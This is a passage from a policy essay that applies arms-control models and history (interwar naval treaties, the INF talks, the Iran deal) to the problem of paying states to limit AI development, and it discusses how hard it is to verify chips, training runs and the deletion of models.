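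Without inspection, the big power can't see the result of the small power's investment, so investing doesn't change the chance of attack and only reduces the damage if one comes. With a 40% chance of attack, investing reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly what the small power gives up by investing. The small power is then willing to go without weapons some of the time, and when it has none, the big power's uncertainty protects it.

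An armed state could reveal its weapons to deter an attack, but it keeps them hidden because the big power might conclude that the state is the dangerous kind. An opportunist may therefore attack when knowing about the weapons would have stopped it.

Whether inspection helps depends on what weapons cost. If they are expensive enough, the small power won't arm even when inspectors reveal everything, so inspection does no harm. If they are cheap, the small power is likely to arm anyway, and opportunists want to know the result. At costs in between, every kind of big power can be better off without inspection, because doubt makes the small power less likely to arm. Benson and Wen similarly found that both sides benefit from doubt only under limited conditions, and that it leads to arming and conflict in others.

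The model has no payments and assumes perfect inspectors, so it shows only why a state might value others' uncertainty about its programme. That would still matter to a payer, because it could raise the price of a verified deal. In the worked example, a state with a weak AI programme would accept restraint for 2, and its restraint is worth 3 to the payer. If the state valued others' doubt about its programme at 1, and a verified deal removed that doubt, the lowest payment it would accept would rise to 3, leaving no gain from a deal. If it valued the doubt at more than 1, it would do better to stay outside the agreement and keep hinting at a stronger programme.

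### Inspectors who see too much

A state can also refuse inspection because of what else the inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to be sure it doesn't. Inspection has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but if it also helps the inspecting side plan an attack or win an arms race, that side may break the deal itself. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much for the deal to hold. If inspection revealed nothing useful beyond whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible.

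How much inspectors need to see depends on how fast a state could cheat. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to a state as long as it isn't caught cheating. Arming in secret lowers its payoff by 0.5 in each period and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon that would leave the state 20 better off than if it were caught. If future gains count as much as present ones, the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 = 1.5.

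In the model, everyone learns at once if the weapon works, so the state loses the 5 if it succeeds or if inspectors catch it first. With a 10% chance of success and a detection chance of t, its expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 5. This equals the temptation of 1.5 when t is 22%. If the chance of success is 20%, the temptation rises to 3.5, and inspectors need a detection chance of about 63%.

A government with chips, electricity and skilled staff could restart an AI programme quickly, so inspectors would need to see a lot. They might need to see even more than the model implies, because a state could train a powerful AI system without outsiders finding out.

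In Coe and Vaynman's history, Britain opposed arms inspections because it was weak. The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspectors, since these ships took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, but Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it had promised to help defend France. The minister in charge of the navy worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". A state with an exaggerated AI programme would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, and the payer could easily mistake its refusal for a sign of hidden strength.

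The Soviet Union and the United States dealt with this problem in the 1980s by limiting inspections. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round, the two sides settled for less access. The American proposal opened one production site to inspectors and used a sensor there to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew they might miss some violations, but judged that they would detect enough.

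Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases can't show how often the problem prevents a deal. Governments also have other reasons to refuse limits, such as wanting to stay ahead. But Iraq, Britain and the superpowers all saw inspection itself as a danger.

### How reliable are checks on AI?

Recent work on verifying an AI agreement is encouraging about large data centres but much less so about everything else. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues propose finding the rest through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. Both papers come from MIRI, which favours a halt. No government has tested such a system under an agreement to limit AI.

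Finding most of the chips may not be enough. If a country had a million chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, 20,000 would still be missing. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

Inspectors would then have to check how the known chips were used. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to limit military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. MIRI's agreement would let companies keep running existing AI systems, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training new ones. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but developers have not yet produced them in the form the agreement needs. Until they do, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips,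 which Scher and colleagues accept could leak sensitive information.

A reliable device that reported only whether a chip was training would be the AI equivalent of the missile sensor. Barnett suggests that governments that didn't trust such a device could switch the chips off and let rivals check that the chips had no power. This would reveal much less about the owner's work, but the owner would lose the income from the chips and so want more compensation.

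The payer can do least about AI systems that already exist. Trained models are so easy to copy that, as Barnett notes, a state could delete one and still be unable to prove it. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a handful. Once a state has trained a dangerous model, a payer can pay it to stop further training but can't be sure it has deleted the model.

Research is also hard to check. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading ones in secret because there are so few. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also refuse to discuss classified research, whether or not it does any.

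The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors broad access to civilian plants but did not provide for monitoring military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this as a compromise, because inspecting the bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack. An AI agreement might leave military data centres closed to inspectors for the same reason. The payer would then have to guess how many chips were inside, and might pay for access, as Washington probably did at Kumchang-ri.
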